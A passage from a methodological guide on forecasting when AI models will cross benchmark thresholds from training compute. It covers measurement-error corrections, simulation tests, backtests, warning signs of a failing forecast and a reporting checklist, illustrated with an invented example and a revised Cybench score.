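| 10^25 FLOP | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 10.0 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 3.6 |

With noisy compute figures, the uncorrected line predicts later models' scores better than the true line until those models average about 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute than the models in the fit. At recent growth rates, that takes about two years. The true line does worse at first because its steeper slope turns each compute error into a larger error in the predicted score. A forecaster who tested only one year ahead would probably reject the correction, then use the uncorrected line for a threshold 2.5 orders of magnitude away, where it is badly wrong.

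When compute is known exactly, the true line predicts best at every distance. Later models whose developers disclosed their compute are therefore the most informative for testing a correction. The forecaster should also check the average signed error, because an error that grows steadily in one direction suggests a wrong slope even when the root-mean-square error is still small.

### Testing the correction on simulated data

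Real data cannot show directly whether a correction recovers the true slope, because nobody knows the true slope. In simulated data, the forecaster sets it. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a true line, a real scatter and the sizes of the measurement errors, and calculate the true crossing point.
2. Generate a dataset with the same number of models, range of compute and mix of confidence classes as the real one.
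3. Run the whole method on it and record the slope, the crossing point and the interval.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and compare the results with the truth.

In the invented example, a forecaster with 35 models who skipped the correction would get a 95% interval that contains the true crossing point only about a quarter of the time. With 200 models, the interval would be narrower and would almost never contain it. If the corrected intervals also contain the crossing point much less than 95% of the time, the program has a bug or the sample is too small for the method.

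The forecaster should then violate the assumptions one at a time. For example, half of the simulated compute error could be Berkson, some models could share a score error, or the trend could bend partway through. Ho and colleagues used artificial series of this kind to learn how often their break test raised false alarms.

Simulation can also show whether a planned backtest is worth running. Suppose the backtest in the invented example uses ten later models that average one order of magnitude more compute. The uncorrected line would be 2.7 points too low on average, but chance alone would move that average by about 1.9 points, so the backtest would often fail to detect the error.

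A simulation cannot show which kind of error the real data contain. If the forecaster simulates classical error, the classical correction will work well, whether or not real compute estimates contain classical error.

### Signs that a forecast is failing

Forecasters can detect some problems before any outcome is known. In the invented example, separate fits to models with Confident, Likely and Speculative compute estimates would give slopes of 9.2, 7.3 and 5.5 if the models differed only in how accurately analysts had estimated their compute. With pure Berkson error, all three slopes would be 10.

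Intervals can also be too narrow for reasons visible in the forecaster's own data. Ho and colleagues gave their overall frontier trend a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year and extrapolated the trend to October 2028. They cautioned that the trend might already have changed, and they found a pace of 0.689 units a year after April 2024, which is above that interval.

Revised scores provide a similar check. Epoch AI recorded a best score of 82% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, at the end of 2025. Anthropic later found that it had marked some correct solutions as wrong. *Section 3*, a transcription of Anthropic's report, lists a revised score of 89% on 35 of the 40 challenges for Claude Opus 4.5, which was already available in 2025. The smaller set may account for part of the difference. Still, an interval of three points either side would have been too narrow for a forecast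 of the best Cybench score at the end of 2025.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The slope is flatter for models with less certain compute | Classical error in compute | Correct each confidence class separately and check whether the slopes then agree |
| The date jumps when one benchmark or model is dropped | The fit depends on a few results | Report the range of dates and retest the influential models |
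| The interval is narrower than the changes between versions of the test | The interval leaves out errors in the scale | Refit on each version and include the differences |
| Backtest errors have the same sign and grow with distance | A wrong slope or a changing trend | Correct for compute error first, then test for a break |
| Cross-validation looks good but the backtest looks bad | The method fills gaps well but extrapolates badly | Base the interval on the backtest errors |
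| The backtest gets worse when the data are frozen | Later revisions had leaked into the test | Report only the frozen result |
| Two routes agree about the past but diverge when compute slows | The data do not separate compute from algorithms | Report both dates |

### A reporting checklist

A published forecast should include:

- the threshold, the version of the test, and an archived copy of the data with its date
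- the number of models in the fit, and how the forecaster treated those without a compute estimate
- the assumed size and type of the compute error, and the evidence for both
- the crossing point in FLOP, with and without the correction
- the range of dates for each trend shape and compute path, and the chance of no crossing by a stated final date
- whether the date refers to the trend, the first capable model or the first recorded score
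- the backtest errors by distance, the number of non-overlapping test periods, and the longest distance tested
- the findings that would make the forecaster withdraw the forecast, such as an audit showing that the benchmark is flawed
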